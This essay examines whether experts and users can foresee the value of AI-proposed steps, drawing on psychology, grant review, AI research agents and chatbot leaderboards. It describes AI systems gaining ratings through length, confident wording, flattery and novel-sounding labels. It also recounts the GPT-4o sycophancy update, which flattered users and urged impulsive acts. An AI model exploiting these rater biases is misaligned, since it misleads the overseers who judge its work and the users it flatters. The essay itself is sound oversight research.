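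On average, repeating a statement modestly increases how true people rate it. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* combined 182 studies published between 1977 and 2025, with 31,184 participants in total. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, it found that repetition raised ratings of truth by 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a repeated statement gets a higher rating than a comparable new one about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The results varied a great deal between studies, depending partly on the type of statement and on the instructions participants had when they first read it.

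An AI system on a long project constantly restates its assumptions. If forty proposals in a row mention the steel wing bolts and the system then switches to titanium, a later proposal that still assumes steel may pass because repetition has made the claim feel right to the rater. These experiments tested trivia, so applying them to engineering is an extrapolation, though a fairly small one. Applying them to familiar methods is a larger one, because they did not test whether people overrate a proposal for resembling what they already do. Studies of experts judging unfamiliar work bear on that question more directly.

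### Technical detail and confident speech

Ease of reading cannot fully explain ratings, because some additions make a text harder to read and still raise its rating. The best-known experiments come from the psychologist Deena Weisberg and her colleagues. According to *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, participants read about a psychological phenomenon and rated how satisfying they found an explanation of it. Good explanations gave a mechanism, while bad ones restated the finding. Each explanation came with or without neuroscience that added nothing to the reasoning.

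The review *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* reports that irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to 81 people with no background in the field, but did not make good ones more satisfying. Students in an introductory neuroscience course responded similarly, and follow-up work found that the effect did not depend on jargon or the length of the explanation. *Idea Technology and Ideology*, which summarizes this research, reports that experts, by contrast, judged good explanations to be worse when neuroscience was added. It also reports that people who compared two explanations directly usually picked the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned the brain.

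Circular justifications for a step in a project are easy to write. "We should ask for the tempering temperature because it is an important property of the bolts" gives no reason for asking, but adding a paragraph on the crystal structure of steel might make it seem to. *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists other features that people like in an explanation, including greater length, more causes and a label for the phenomenon that explains nothing. A system could add any of these with almost no effort.

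The neuroscience findings have a mixed record, however. An early study found brain images persuasive, but later ones mostly did not. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* cites two reviews and several other studies that could not reproduce the early result. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, describe attempts to replicate both the text and the image effects as largely unsuccessful. In their two experiments, people judged a neuroscience study sound when its result agreed with what they already believed, and faulted the same study when it did not. If that is the main mechanism, conclusions a rater already holds would sway her more than technical decoration, and in a design project those conclusions will often be the conventional ones.

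Confidence is a further cue. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* had people work in pairs on problems where one might hold strong evidence and another weak evidence. Whoever suggested an answer first tended to persuade the other, however good the evidence behind it was. This happened in typed conversation as well as face to face, which suggests that words and timing carry confidence more than voice or expression does. (Other research, which *Paralinguistic Features Communicated through Voice can Affect Appraisals of Confidence* reviews, finds that listeners also infer expertise and credibility from a confident voice.)

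Yet going by confidence was a good rule in that experiment, because partners with strong evidence spoke first almost three times as often as partners with weak evidence. People seem to hold back when they know their evidence is thin. The rule works only if speakers do this, and training on ratings gives an AI system no incentive to hold back. If confident wording raises the rating of a weak proposal as much as that of a strong one, training will favour confident wording in both, and raters will no longer be able to use confidence to tell them apart.

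### When recognition is knowledge

People also have good reasons to use the other cues. Hassan and Barber note that fluent statements are often true in everyday life, which is how people come to use fluency as a sign of truth. A well-argued proposal is usually easier to follow than a muddled one. Tversky and Kahneman say that typical events are generally frequent, and that judging by resemblance goes wrong in particular circumstances, such as when an outcome is typical but very specific. A rater who prefers the clear, conventional step will therefore often be right. In the earlier model, her foresight, $a$, is well above zero even when she cannot trace any of the step's consequences.

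Sometimes recognition amounts to real skill. Chess masters see good moves at once because, on one estimate, they have stored 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Experienced nurses in newborn intensive care units could tell that a baby was developing an infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they could not say how. Both examples come from *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), which Kahneman and Gary Klein wrote to find out where they disagreed. Klein had spent his career studying the successes of expert intuition, and Kahneman had studied its failures. They agreed on most points, including the decision theorist Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition".

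They set two conditions for trusting such a judgement. The environment must be regular enough to offer signs that reliably go with what happens next, and the person must have had a chance to learn these signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses and fire commanders meet both conditions. Long-range political forecasters fail the first, because large historical developments are too complex to predict, and highly educated specialists forecast them no better than untrained newspaper readers did. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that the conditions are linked, because experience gives accurate feedback only when the task is predictable.

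Expertise is also narrower than it looks. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable and poor at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Experts cannot easily tell where their skill stops, because an intuition based on skill feels the same as one that comes from unknowingly answering an easier question. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but he still felt certain when he made them.

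An engineer who rates an AI system's steps may meet both conditions for ordinary steps, such as ordering bolts, because she has done them before and seen the results. She is less likely to meet them for steps that are unlike anything in her career, or whose effects appear only months later in combination with hundreds of others. If she rates ten thousand of these steps before they are taken and never learns what they led to, she may well become faster, more consistent and more confident without getting any better at telling which steps help.

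Process-based feedback does not strictly forbid showing a rater how earlier projects turned out before she rates a new one, and doing so might help. But if she learns that designs with gentle load tests tend to pass, without learning why, she may start to approve of gentle load tests. She needs feedback on whether a step really helped the project, which is harder to get than a final score.

Her feedback would also be lopsided. Training makes the steps she marks down rarer, so she would see few results from the kinds of step she distrusts. Kahneman and Klein describe an extreme case of misleading feedback, taken from the psychologist Robin Hogarth. An early twentieth-century doctor was proud of predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so infected them.

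Replacing the rater with a model trained on her scores would not solve this, although the model's consistency might help. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their personality test profiles. For each clinician, he fitted a formula that copied how that clinician weighed the test scores, then applied it to new cases. The formulas almost always did better than the clinicians they imitated, because they treated like cases alike. A model could outperform the rater for the same reason, but it would also consistently apply any weight she gives to polish.

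### Texts that change to suit the rater

Most of these experiments used a sentence or a paragraph, and most participants were students or members of the public with no stake in the answer. None of them rated a step in a long project. A specialist with an hour and access to the project's files can do many things that a student with a questionnaire cannot. The experts who saw through the irrelevant neuroscience are some evidence that this advantage matters, but the doctors who ranked symptoms are evidence against relying on it.

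One might also object that the examples are contrived. Kahneman and Tversky wrote the sketch of Tom W. so that judging by resemblance would lead to the wrong answer, and on ordinary questions it would lead to the right one more often. The sizes of these effects are therefore a poor guide to how often a rater will go wrong on steps that nobody designed to mislead her.

That protection may not last under training, however. The experimenters wrote their texts once and showed everybody the same ones. Training keeps selecting the best-rated versions of a step, so it can find cases where a cue is misleading, even if nobody meant to write them. A small bias is then enough to matter. Suppose that half of 100 proposed steps have the 0.37 standard deviation advantage that repetition gives a statement, and that the steps are otherwise equally good. The favoured kind wins a single comparison about 60%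 of the time, but the best-rated of the 100 is of that kind about 70% of the time, and the next round of training starts from a pool that contains more steps of that kind. Raters might learn to discount the cue as it becomes common, as readers learn to discount advertising. Experiments of this kind cannot show whether they would, because the texts do not change in response to the ratings.

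## Experts judging unfamiliar moves and plans before the results

In the laboratory experiments, psychologists knew the right answers from the start, but experts outside the laboratory sometimes judge something unfamiliar in their own field and learn only later whether it worked. The most famous case is AlphaGo's Move 37, from the second game of its match against Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016.

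A contributor to Google Arts & Culture recalls that AlphaGo's Move 37 went against all conventional teaching, and that AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance of a human player choosing it. AlphaGo had first learned to predict human moves from records of human games, and it used these predictions to decide which moves to consider. It then improved by playing against itself. It could therefore rate Move 37 as very unlikely for an expert to play and still select it as the best move it could find for winning.

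The one-in-ten-thousand figure estimates how likely a player is to think of the move. A rater has an easier job, because the move is already on the board. Fan Hui, a three-time European champion, had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the previous October and had since advised its developers. Like the commentators, he didn't know what to make of the move at first. After about ten seconds he saw how it connected with the 18 black stones AlphaGo had already played. Much of the game was still to be played, so he wasn't simply reasoning back from the win.

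But Fan Hui was an unusual rater, because he had spent months with the system and knew it had made the move. He had reason to look twice at an odd move from a program that had beaten him five times in a row, and most raters would not give an unknown system that much credit. People also remember Move 37 because AlphaGo won the game. In the fourth game, which Lee won, AlphaGo played several moves that looked bad to the commentators and were bad. Move 37 is good evidence that experts' first reaction to an unfamiliar step can be distrust, and that a little study can correct it. It doesn't show how often the distrust is mistaken, because nobody keeps a record of the strange moves that turned out to be bad.

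### Teaching grandmasters to find such moves

Experts might also learn to foresee unfamiliar moves in general. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this with four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. The researchers searched its internal activity for patterns, which they called concepts, that distinguished the move sequences it chose from the worse ones it rejected.

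The researchers eliminated 97.6% of these concepts because a weaker version of AlphaZero could not learn them from examples. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games did not express those concepts better than human games did.

Each grandmaster first solved puzzles built around three or four concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching and 24 of 51 afterwards. The grandmaster with the lowest initial score went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and the one with the highest went from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Of the 13 concepts, results improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

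One chess puzzle shows why such moves are hard to rate in advance. The grandmaster placed a bishop on a natural square, where it helped control the centre. AlphaZero put it on a different square, where a black pawn could chase it away, and then moved it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour looks like a wasted move, but it makes a queen sacrifice possible four moves later. White gives up the queen, worth nine points in the usual count, for a knight and a bishop worth six. White would be lost after this exchange if the black pawn had not moved and left its king exposed. A rater who didn't follow the line as far as the sacrifice could mark the detour down, even with the whole board in view.

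The grandmasters appreciated many of these ideas once they saw them, but called them "not natural" and "hard to spot". Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept. It had only four participants and no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's continuations, so some of the improvement may come from easier puzzles or from the players learning to look for something odd. Answers counted as correct only if they agreed with AlphaZero's. But the grandmasters had to find the moves themselves, which is probably harder than judging a move they are shown.

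The study therefore offers some evidence that experts can learn to foresee where strange moves lead, at least in a game they already know extremely well. But AlphaZero, which taught them, could identify good strange moves because it had trained on the results of its games. This is a difficulty for process-based feedback, since developers who avoid outcome-based feedback on aeroplane design would have no similar system to teach their raters. They would have records of past projects, but those projects are few and slow to finish, and hardly anybody tried the strange steps in them.

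### How a proposal differs from a move

Unlike a move in chess or Go, which comes without an argument, a research proposal is almost entirely argument, so its author can improve its rating without improving the plan. The proposal's success can also depend on which team carries it out, whereas a chess move is equally strong for any player who follows it up correctly.

Research has no outcome as clear as checkmate. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent a set of finished papers, with their results, to two separate committees. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. When researchers test whether experts foresaw a proposal's success, they usually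 measure success by another expert opinion or by how often other scientists cited the work, and both measures are noisy.

### Grant panels

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran a real grant competition in medical research and randomly assigned 142 evaluators to 15 proposals, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. They measured novelty independently of the evaluators, by counting how many of a proposal's pairs of subject keywords had never appeared together in earlier publications.

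Evaluators preferred conventional proposals and gave lower scores to highly novel ones. Because proposals were assigned at random, this can't be the result of novel proposals going to harsher evaluators. Evaluators also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field, perhaps because specialists see more faults in work they understand. So a familiar method can raise a rating while a familiar subject lowers it.

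Boudreau and colleagues compared the evaluators' scores with the projects' novelty, not with what the projects later achieved, so the competition does not show that the evaluators were wrong. Highly novel projects may well fail more often. If they do, a lower score is a reasonable forecast, though a funder who wants a few great successes might still back such projects.

In *Big names or big ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) compared review panels' scores with later results for more than 130,000 research grants that the US National Institutes of Health funded between 1980 and 2008. A score one standard deviation worse went with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer follow-on patents. The pattern persisted after they accounted for the applicant's publications, earlier grants, institution and career stage, so the panels were not only rewarding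 famous names. This is the best evidence in this section that expert raters have real foresight about long projects.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They looked only at the 102,740 funded grants that panels had placed in the top 20%, and found that the scores did a poor job of separating the more productive projects from the less productive ones. They consider the top 20% the relevant range because the agency often funds only about a tenth of applications.

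The two findings are compatible. If panel scores had a correlation of 0.3 with later success across all applications, the correlation within the best-scored fifth would be only about 0.15, even if the panels judged equally well throughout, because the scores in that group differ so little. A panel may be able to tell a decent proposal from a poor one but have little idea which of two strong ones is better. Training that reinforces the best-rated of many steps relies heavily on raters' ability to choose between strong options, particularly once a system has stopped proposing obviously bad ones.

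Li and Agha's data leave out almost all the projects that panels turned down, so nobody knows how those projects would have done. The data are still somewhat encouraging for raters of AI systems, because panel scores carry some information even though applicants have spent decades learning what panels like. But applicants have to carry out their own proposals and then face a panel again with their record, which discourages empty promises, whereas an AI system under process-based feedback is never penalized for failing to deliver what it promised.

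### Research ideas before and after the experiments

The closest existing test of raters' foresight about AI-written plans is *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), from Stanford University. It builds on an earlier study in which experts in language processing rated research ideas without knowing whether other experts or an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written them. The raters found the AI ideas more novel, with ratings averaging 5.64 against 4.84 for the human ones. For the 2025 paper, researchers carried out 43 of the ideas, 19 human and 24 AI.

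The researchers who did this work each got a random idea from a topic they had chosen. They had three months to write a short paper and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, scored the finished work in 181 reviews. The scores below run from 1 to 10.

| Measure | Human ideas, before | AI ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, after |
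|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 5.78 | 4.90 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 5.65 | 4.48 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 6.00 | 4.78 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 5.38 | 3.97 | 3.41 |

Before the work was done, reviewers expected the AI ideas to be 1.2 points more effective than the human ideas, but afterwards they judged them 0.7 points less effective. This reversal is not statistically significant when each idea counts once, but the AI ideas' scores fell significantly further than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. Training a system on the earlier scores would have favoured the AI system's kind of idea, with no sign that these ideas led to better research.

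Within each group, the early scores also predicted little. For effectiveness, early and later scores correlated at 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ideas. For the overall score, the correlations were −0.09 and 0.16. These figures are imprecise because there were so few projects, and most are compatible with a true correlation of 0.4. Disagreement among reviewers also lowers them. Kirgis and colleagues report that about half of the variation in NeurIPS review scores was subjective. If the same holds here, scores from two panels of four reviewers reading the same finished papers should still correlate at about 0.8, so disagreement alone is unlikely to explain correlations near zero.

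Some reviewers knew they were guessing. One wrote that an AI idea was "pretty hard to predict" and would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. Another said much the same about a different idea. Si and colleagues observe that reviewers rating ideas often assumed the method would work. These reviewers were answering an easier question than the one their scores were meant to answer, much as people did in the psychology experiments.

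Novelty is the most revealing measure, because a method's originality shouldn't depend on whether it works. The methods did not change, yet the AI ideas lost a full point for novelty while the human ideas lost almost nothing. Most likely, the AI ideas sounded newer than they were, and reading a finished paper made this obvious. Disappointing results may also have lowered every score, including novelty.

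The AI ideas had also gone through a selection process that the human ideas had not. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which maps the reasoning of the earlier study, the system generated 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The human experts wrote one idea each. If the model ranked ideas by the same qualities that human readers reward, the AI ideas that reached the reviewers were the ones with the most of those qualities, as in the earlier arithmetic about picking the best-rated of many candidates. Nobody trained the system on the reviewers' scores, so the study shows what selection alone may do.

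### Other explanations for the drop

The people who carried out the AI ideas spent 94 hours on average, against 113 for the human ideas, so they might have done a worse job. But reviewers rated the quality of the code the same for both groups and found both kinds of project about equally faithful to the original idea. The people working on AI ideas also said they knew their topics slightly better.

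Changes to the experiments explain a little more of the drop in the AI ideas' scores. The AI system often proposed studies with large numbers of human participants, which the researchers could not afford. Reviewers of one idea, about cultural differences in language, had been excited by its plan to have native speakers rate the results. The researcher used a language model instead, and a later reviewer criticized the substitution. Researchers made this kind of change to six AI ideas and no human ones. When Si and colleagues removed those six from the analysis, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

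Reviewers applied stricter standards to the finished papers, whether the ideas came from humans or AI. They considered missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and cost, which reviewers of the ideas had rarely mentioned. That may explain the 0.6 points that human ideas lost on the overall score, but not the 2 points that AI ideas lost.

A rater could have found some of the faults before seeing any results by looking up the datasets. One AI idea involved a dataset that does not exist, and another relied on two datasets that lacked the information it needed. Checking would have given the rater some evidence of how carefully the system had worked out its plan, though not of whether the method worked.

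All 43 ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, and the system that wrote them is now two years old. A better system might write ideas that work when tested. It might also write ideas that only sound more convincing, and reviewers like those in the earlier study would have trouble telling the two apart.

### Distrust of the new and a taste for the new

Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators mark novelty down, while the reviewers of AI ideas in the Stanford study seem to have been drawn to it. The studies measured novelty differently. Boudreau's team counted unusual combinations of subjects, whether or not evaluators noticed them, while the Stanford study used the reviewers' own judgments of what was new.

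The ideas themselves may matter more. The AI ideas had names such as "Contrastive Semantic Pivot Prompting" and "Empathetic Cascading Networks", but they proposed the field's usual kind of experiment, which is to word a prompt differently and measure the scores. Reviewers could easily follow them and picture them succeeding. A medical proposal that combines two subjects for the first time is much harder for an evaluator to picture. If this explanation is right, raters like familiar plans with unfamiliar labels and distrust plans that are unfamiliar in substance. None of these results test the explanation directly, but it would reconcile them, and a system that learned from such raters would be rewarded for inventing new names for ordinary steps.

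The stakes also differed, because the medical evaluators were deciding who would get money, while the reviewers of AI ideas were scoring them for a study. People who have to defend a decision may be more cautious.

### Predicting a single result

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked human experts and a language model which of two competing ideas from published AI papers had performed better on the same tests. In language processing, the experts chose correctly 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. The model, which the researchers had trained on earlier pairs and which could search the literature, reached 64.4%. The descriptions therefore contained some information about the results that the experts did not use.

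Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, showed neuroscientists two versions of a study's summary, one with the real findings and one with altered findings. The neuroscientists picked the real one about 63% of the time, and language models about 81%. This is modest foresight, although both versions were complete, so a reader may sometimes have chosen the more coherent one.

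Si and colleagues suggest using models that predict results as a source of reward for AI systems that generate ideas. This would give raters foresight they lack. But approval based on such a model would depend partly on outcomes, which would bring back some of the risk that MONA is meant to remove.

### Reasonable beginnings and bad papers

Kirgis and colleagues used newer systems and a larger task. They gave AI agents the central research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far they can be controlled. The other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resembles the data a model was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and a separate computing budget. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results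 as if reviewing them for the conference.

They rejected both papers. On a scale of 1 to 6, the paper on personas got a 2 and the paper on tables got a 1. A repeat of the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had similar problems.

Yet the original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable, interesting and similar to what they had tried early on themselves. A rater with this much expertise would have approved those steps, with good reason. But the agents then tested their hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, got poor results and dropped them. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agent working on tables tried a few signals, which failed, and then argued that no signal of this kind could work. David Africa, who graded the paper on personas, noted that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less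 interesting" as the agent discarded each one.

Approving the opening steps was therefore not a mistake, but it predicted little about the whole project. A rater judging single steps would have had to notice when the agent gave up a promising hypothesis after a test too weak to justify dropping it. An expert can do this with hardly any prediction, by checking whether the test had enough data. But she could easily miss the error, because abandoning an idea after a failed test looks like careful science.

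The graders had answered the same questions themselves and knew that an AI system had written the papers, so they may have preferred their own approaches, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. But the scores do not suggest that they were strongly hostile to unfamiliar approaches. The paper on personas scored 3 out of 4 for originality, its best mark, and the other paper scored 2. The graders mainly criticized the choices of data, conclusions that did not follow and unclear writing, and the agents' own AI reviewers raised many of the same points. Two papers are too few to show how good such agents are in general, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

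Those graders judged results, so their grades do not measure foresight. But Kirgis and colleagues also surveyed twelve of their coauthors before the experiments, without telling them the research questions. The median forecast was a 30% chance that the agents would earn at least a weak acceptance and a 60% chance that they would produce minor findings of interest to the original authors. Neither agent earned an acceptance, but both produced such findings. Ten of the twelve rightly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid. Of the eleven who answered the more detailed questions, nine expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix, but the agents completed all the engineering. Seven expected them to select favourable results, but a review of the logs found no significant sign of it. The forecasters were unsure of their answers and disagreed widely,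 and their uncertainty seems to have been justified.

The agents could also consult AI reviewers while they worked. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the built-in reviewer never recommended acceptance, but it usually gave a weak rejection, which was milder than the experts' view. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight in their final reports. The stricter reviewers were right about these two papers, but since both papers were bad, this doesn't show whether those reviewers recognised poor research or would have rejected anything.

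## Preference data and live products: what raters of AI output reward

People who use chatbots rate far more AI output than expert panels do. Some compare two answers to the same question for pay, and others press a thumbs-up button or vote on a public leaderboard. Most rate finished answers to short questions, and they could often check those answers. Their ratings are therefore better evidence of what people reward when they don't check than of how well they foresee the course of a long project.

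Three papers from the autumn of 2023 identified qualities that raise ratings without making an answer more accurate. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, in *A Long Way to Go*, found that reward models, which developers train to predict people's preferences, gave longer answers higher scores. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had a language model write more and less assertive answers, and raters underestimated the rate of factual errors in the assertive ones. Sharma, Tong and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's views, a kind of agreement researchers call sycophancy. Raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user's mistake to a correct one. The models in these papers are long out of date, and much larger collections of votes have appeared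 since.

### Length and formatting

In September 2025 Scale AI, a company that sells data to AI developers, launched a leaderboard based on its own chat application. The application occasionally shows a user two answers, one from the model she has been using and one from another, without naming either model. Users can pick a winner or declare a tie. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (very roughly 1,500 words) longer than its rival, and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. For comparison, by the usual formula for such scores, the top model on the leaderboard would beat Llama 4 Maverick, which ranked near the bottom, about 66% of the time.

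Nearly 89% of these users had a college degree, and more than half had an advanced or professional one. But most of their questions required no more than high school or undergraduate knowledge, and only 12.4% were about coding.

Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, although the wait itself does not help them. Scale AI suspects that people took the delay as a sign of deeper thought, but allows that an unmeasured factor may explain the link. Longer reasoning could be that factor, since models that reason at length before answering are slower, and they did beat their faster versions on difficult questions. That result also shows that the votes partly reflect the substance of the answers.

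The Chatbot Arena leaderboard lets anyone submit a question and vote between two anonymous answers. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) estimated how much each feature of an answer's style affected these votes. Length had a weight of 0.24, about eight times that of headings, the next largest. Lists and bold type had smaller weights, and the weight for emojis was close to zero.

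Formatting matters more to raters when one of the answers has none. OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text in Scale AI's application, which displays formatting, and it rose from ninth place to fifth when Scale AI corrected its rankings for formatting alone.

### How far rankings move

Both leaderboards turn votes into rankings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model $m$ a strength $\beta_m$ and assumes that the difference in strength determines how often one beats another. Correcting for style adds a term:

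$$P(m_1 \text{ beats } m_2) = \sigma(\beta_{m_1} - \beta_{m_2} + \gamma\,\phi), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\phi$ is the difference in style between the two answers, such as the difference in length, and $\gamma$ is the weight that voters seem to give it. The fit estimates the strengths and $\gamma$ together from all the votes. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of comparisons, a gap in strength of about 0.41. If A usually writes longer answers and length accounts for 0.30 of the gap in the fit, 0.11 remains, and A would win about 53% of the time if the answers were equally long.

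*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, August 2024) applied this correction to the Arena's rankings. Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

Scale AI's ranking moved less a year later. The table gives some of the thirteen models it ranked.

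| Model | Rank without correction | Corrected for length | Corrected for length, formatting and loading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| o3 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13 | 12 | 12 |

No model moved more than three places under the full style correction, and the weakest models stayed at the bottom. Votes separated strong models from weak ones with or without the correction, but the order among the strong ones depended on how Scale AI treated style. Grant panels had similar difficulty ranking the best-scored applications.

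The correction also differs by task. The *Leaderboard Changelog* of Arena, as Chatbot Arena's operator is now called, reports that Arena returned to uncorrected scores for search in August 2025 because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. Arena found two other biases when it began turning ordinary conversations into comparisons in 2026. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same developer as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. The second bias looks like a preference for the familiar, though a model may also be better at continuing a conversation that a closely related model began.

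Harder questions might make voters pay more attention to substance. In November 2025 Arena set up a separate ranking for expert-level questions, which it identifies by their specificity and the depth of reasoning they need. These make up 5.5% of the total, and Arena says they separate the models more sharply. That could be because specialists are voting and notice real differences between the answers. But Arena selects the questions, not the people who ask them, so the voters may not be specialists. The models' answers could also differ more in style when the questions are hard.

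### Tone, agreement and the GPT-4o update

Chen and colleagues also had a language model sort answers by tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers beat mildly negative ones, probably because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them. These are raw win rates. When the analysis controlled for length, a very positive tone had only about an eighth as much weight as length did.

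When Chen and colleagues corrected for tone as well as length and formatting, Claude 3.7 rose and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell. Arena had already said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The tone results concern warmth rather than certainty, so they do not repeat the 2023 test of assertive answers.

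Agreement with the user has had more serious consequences in a live product. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

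OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. The company sided with the users and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The expert testers judged the update better than the users did, but they only sensed a problem and did not predict how the update would affect people.

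Users give a thumbs-up moments after reading an answer, before they have acted on it. Someone who is told that her plan to confront her boss is brave knows at once whether she liked hearing it, but not yet whether the confrontation will go well. Like a rater who scores a step before seeing its results, she is judging without knowing the outcome, but she is also the person the answer flatters, which a hired rater usually is not. The episode is therefore strong evidence about immediate approval from users and weaker evidence about raters with no stake in the answer.

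It is also uncertain how much the thumbs ratings contributed. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI reports no comparison in which only the thumbs signal differed.

OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the matter, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would penalise advice that users come to regret. But long-term satisfaction is closer to an outcome, and rewarding it gives a system a reason to influence the user over many conversations. MONA removes this kind of multi-step incentive.

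### Longer tasks and model judges

Votes get harder to interpret as tasks get longer. Arena says that agents have become harder to evaluate because people give them more varied and more complex work. Its ranking of agents, launched in June 2026, therefore adds behavioural signals such as file downloads, expressions of disapproval and retries.

Those signals have also had faults. Until September 2026, the score for how well a model takes correction counted only whether it fixed a mistake right after the user pointed it out, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score, and one that got things right the first time earned nothing. The signals are also immediate. A user who downloads a file evidently wanted it, but it may not be clear for months whether the file helps her project.

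In October, Arena began using a language model to judge whether a command that an agent ran had really failed. The simple rules it replaced had flagged correct tests as failures and missed errors that other commands hid. A language model suits this task because the session record contains the answer.

Model judges are less reliable on unfamiliar material. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys models that score reasoning, including process reward models. It reports that many still struggle when a question's subject or difficulty differs from their training data, or when only the format of the reasoning differs. It also reports that language models that reason better about mathematics and code tend to judge better. More capable models should therefore become better raters of steps they can check. Their sensitivity to format is a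 worry for steps they cannot check, because a system working beyond human ability will produce reasoning unlike anything its judge has seen.

### A company that doubled its output

Software engineers are specialists who judge one another's work every day, and much of that work now comes from AI. They submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can review and comment on before someone merges it into the shared code. If a change causes trouble, they can revert it.

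*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests with the help of AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. Part of the rise reflects company-wide trends, and the researchers' main estimate is that using AI multiplied the number of pull requests by about 1.5.

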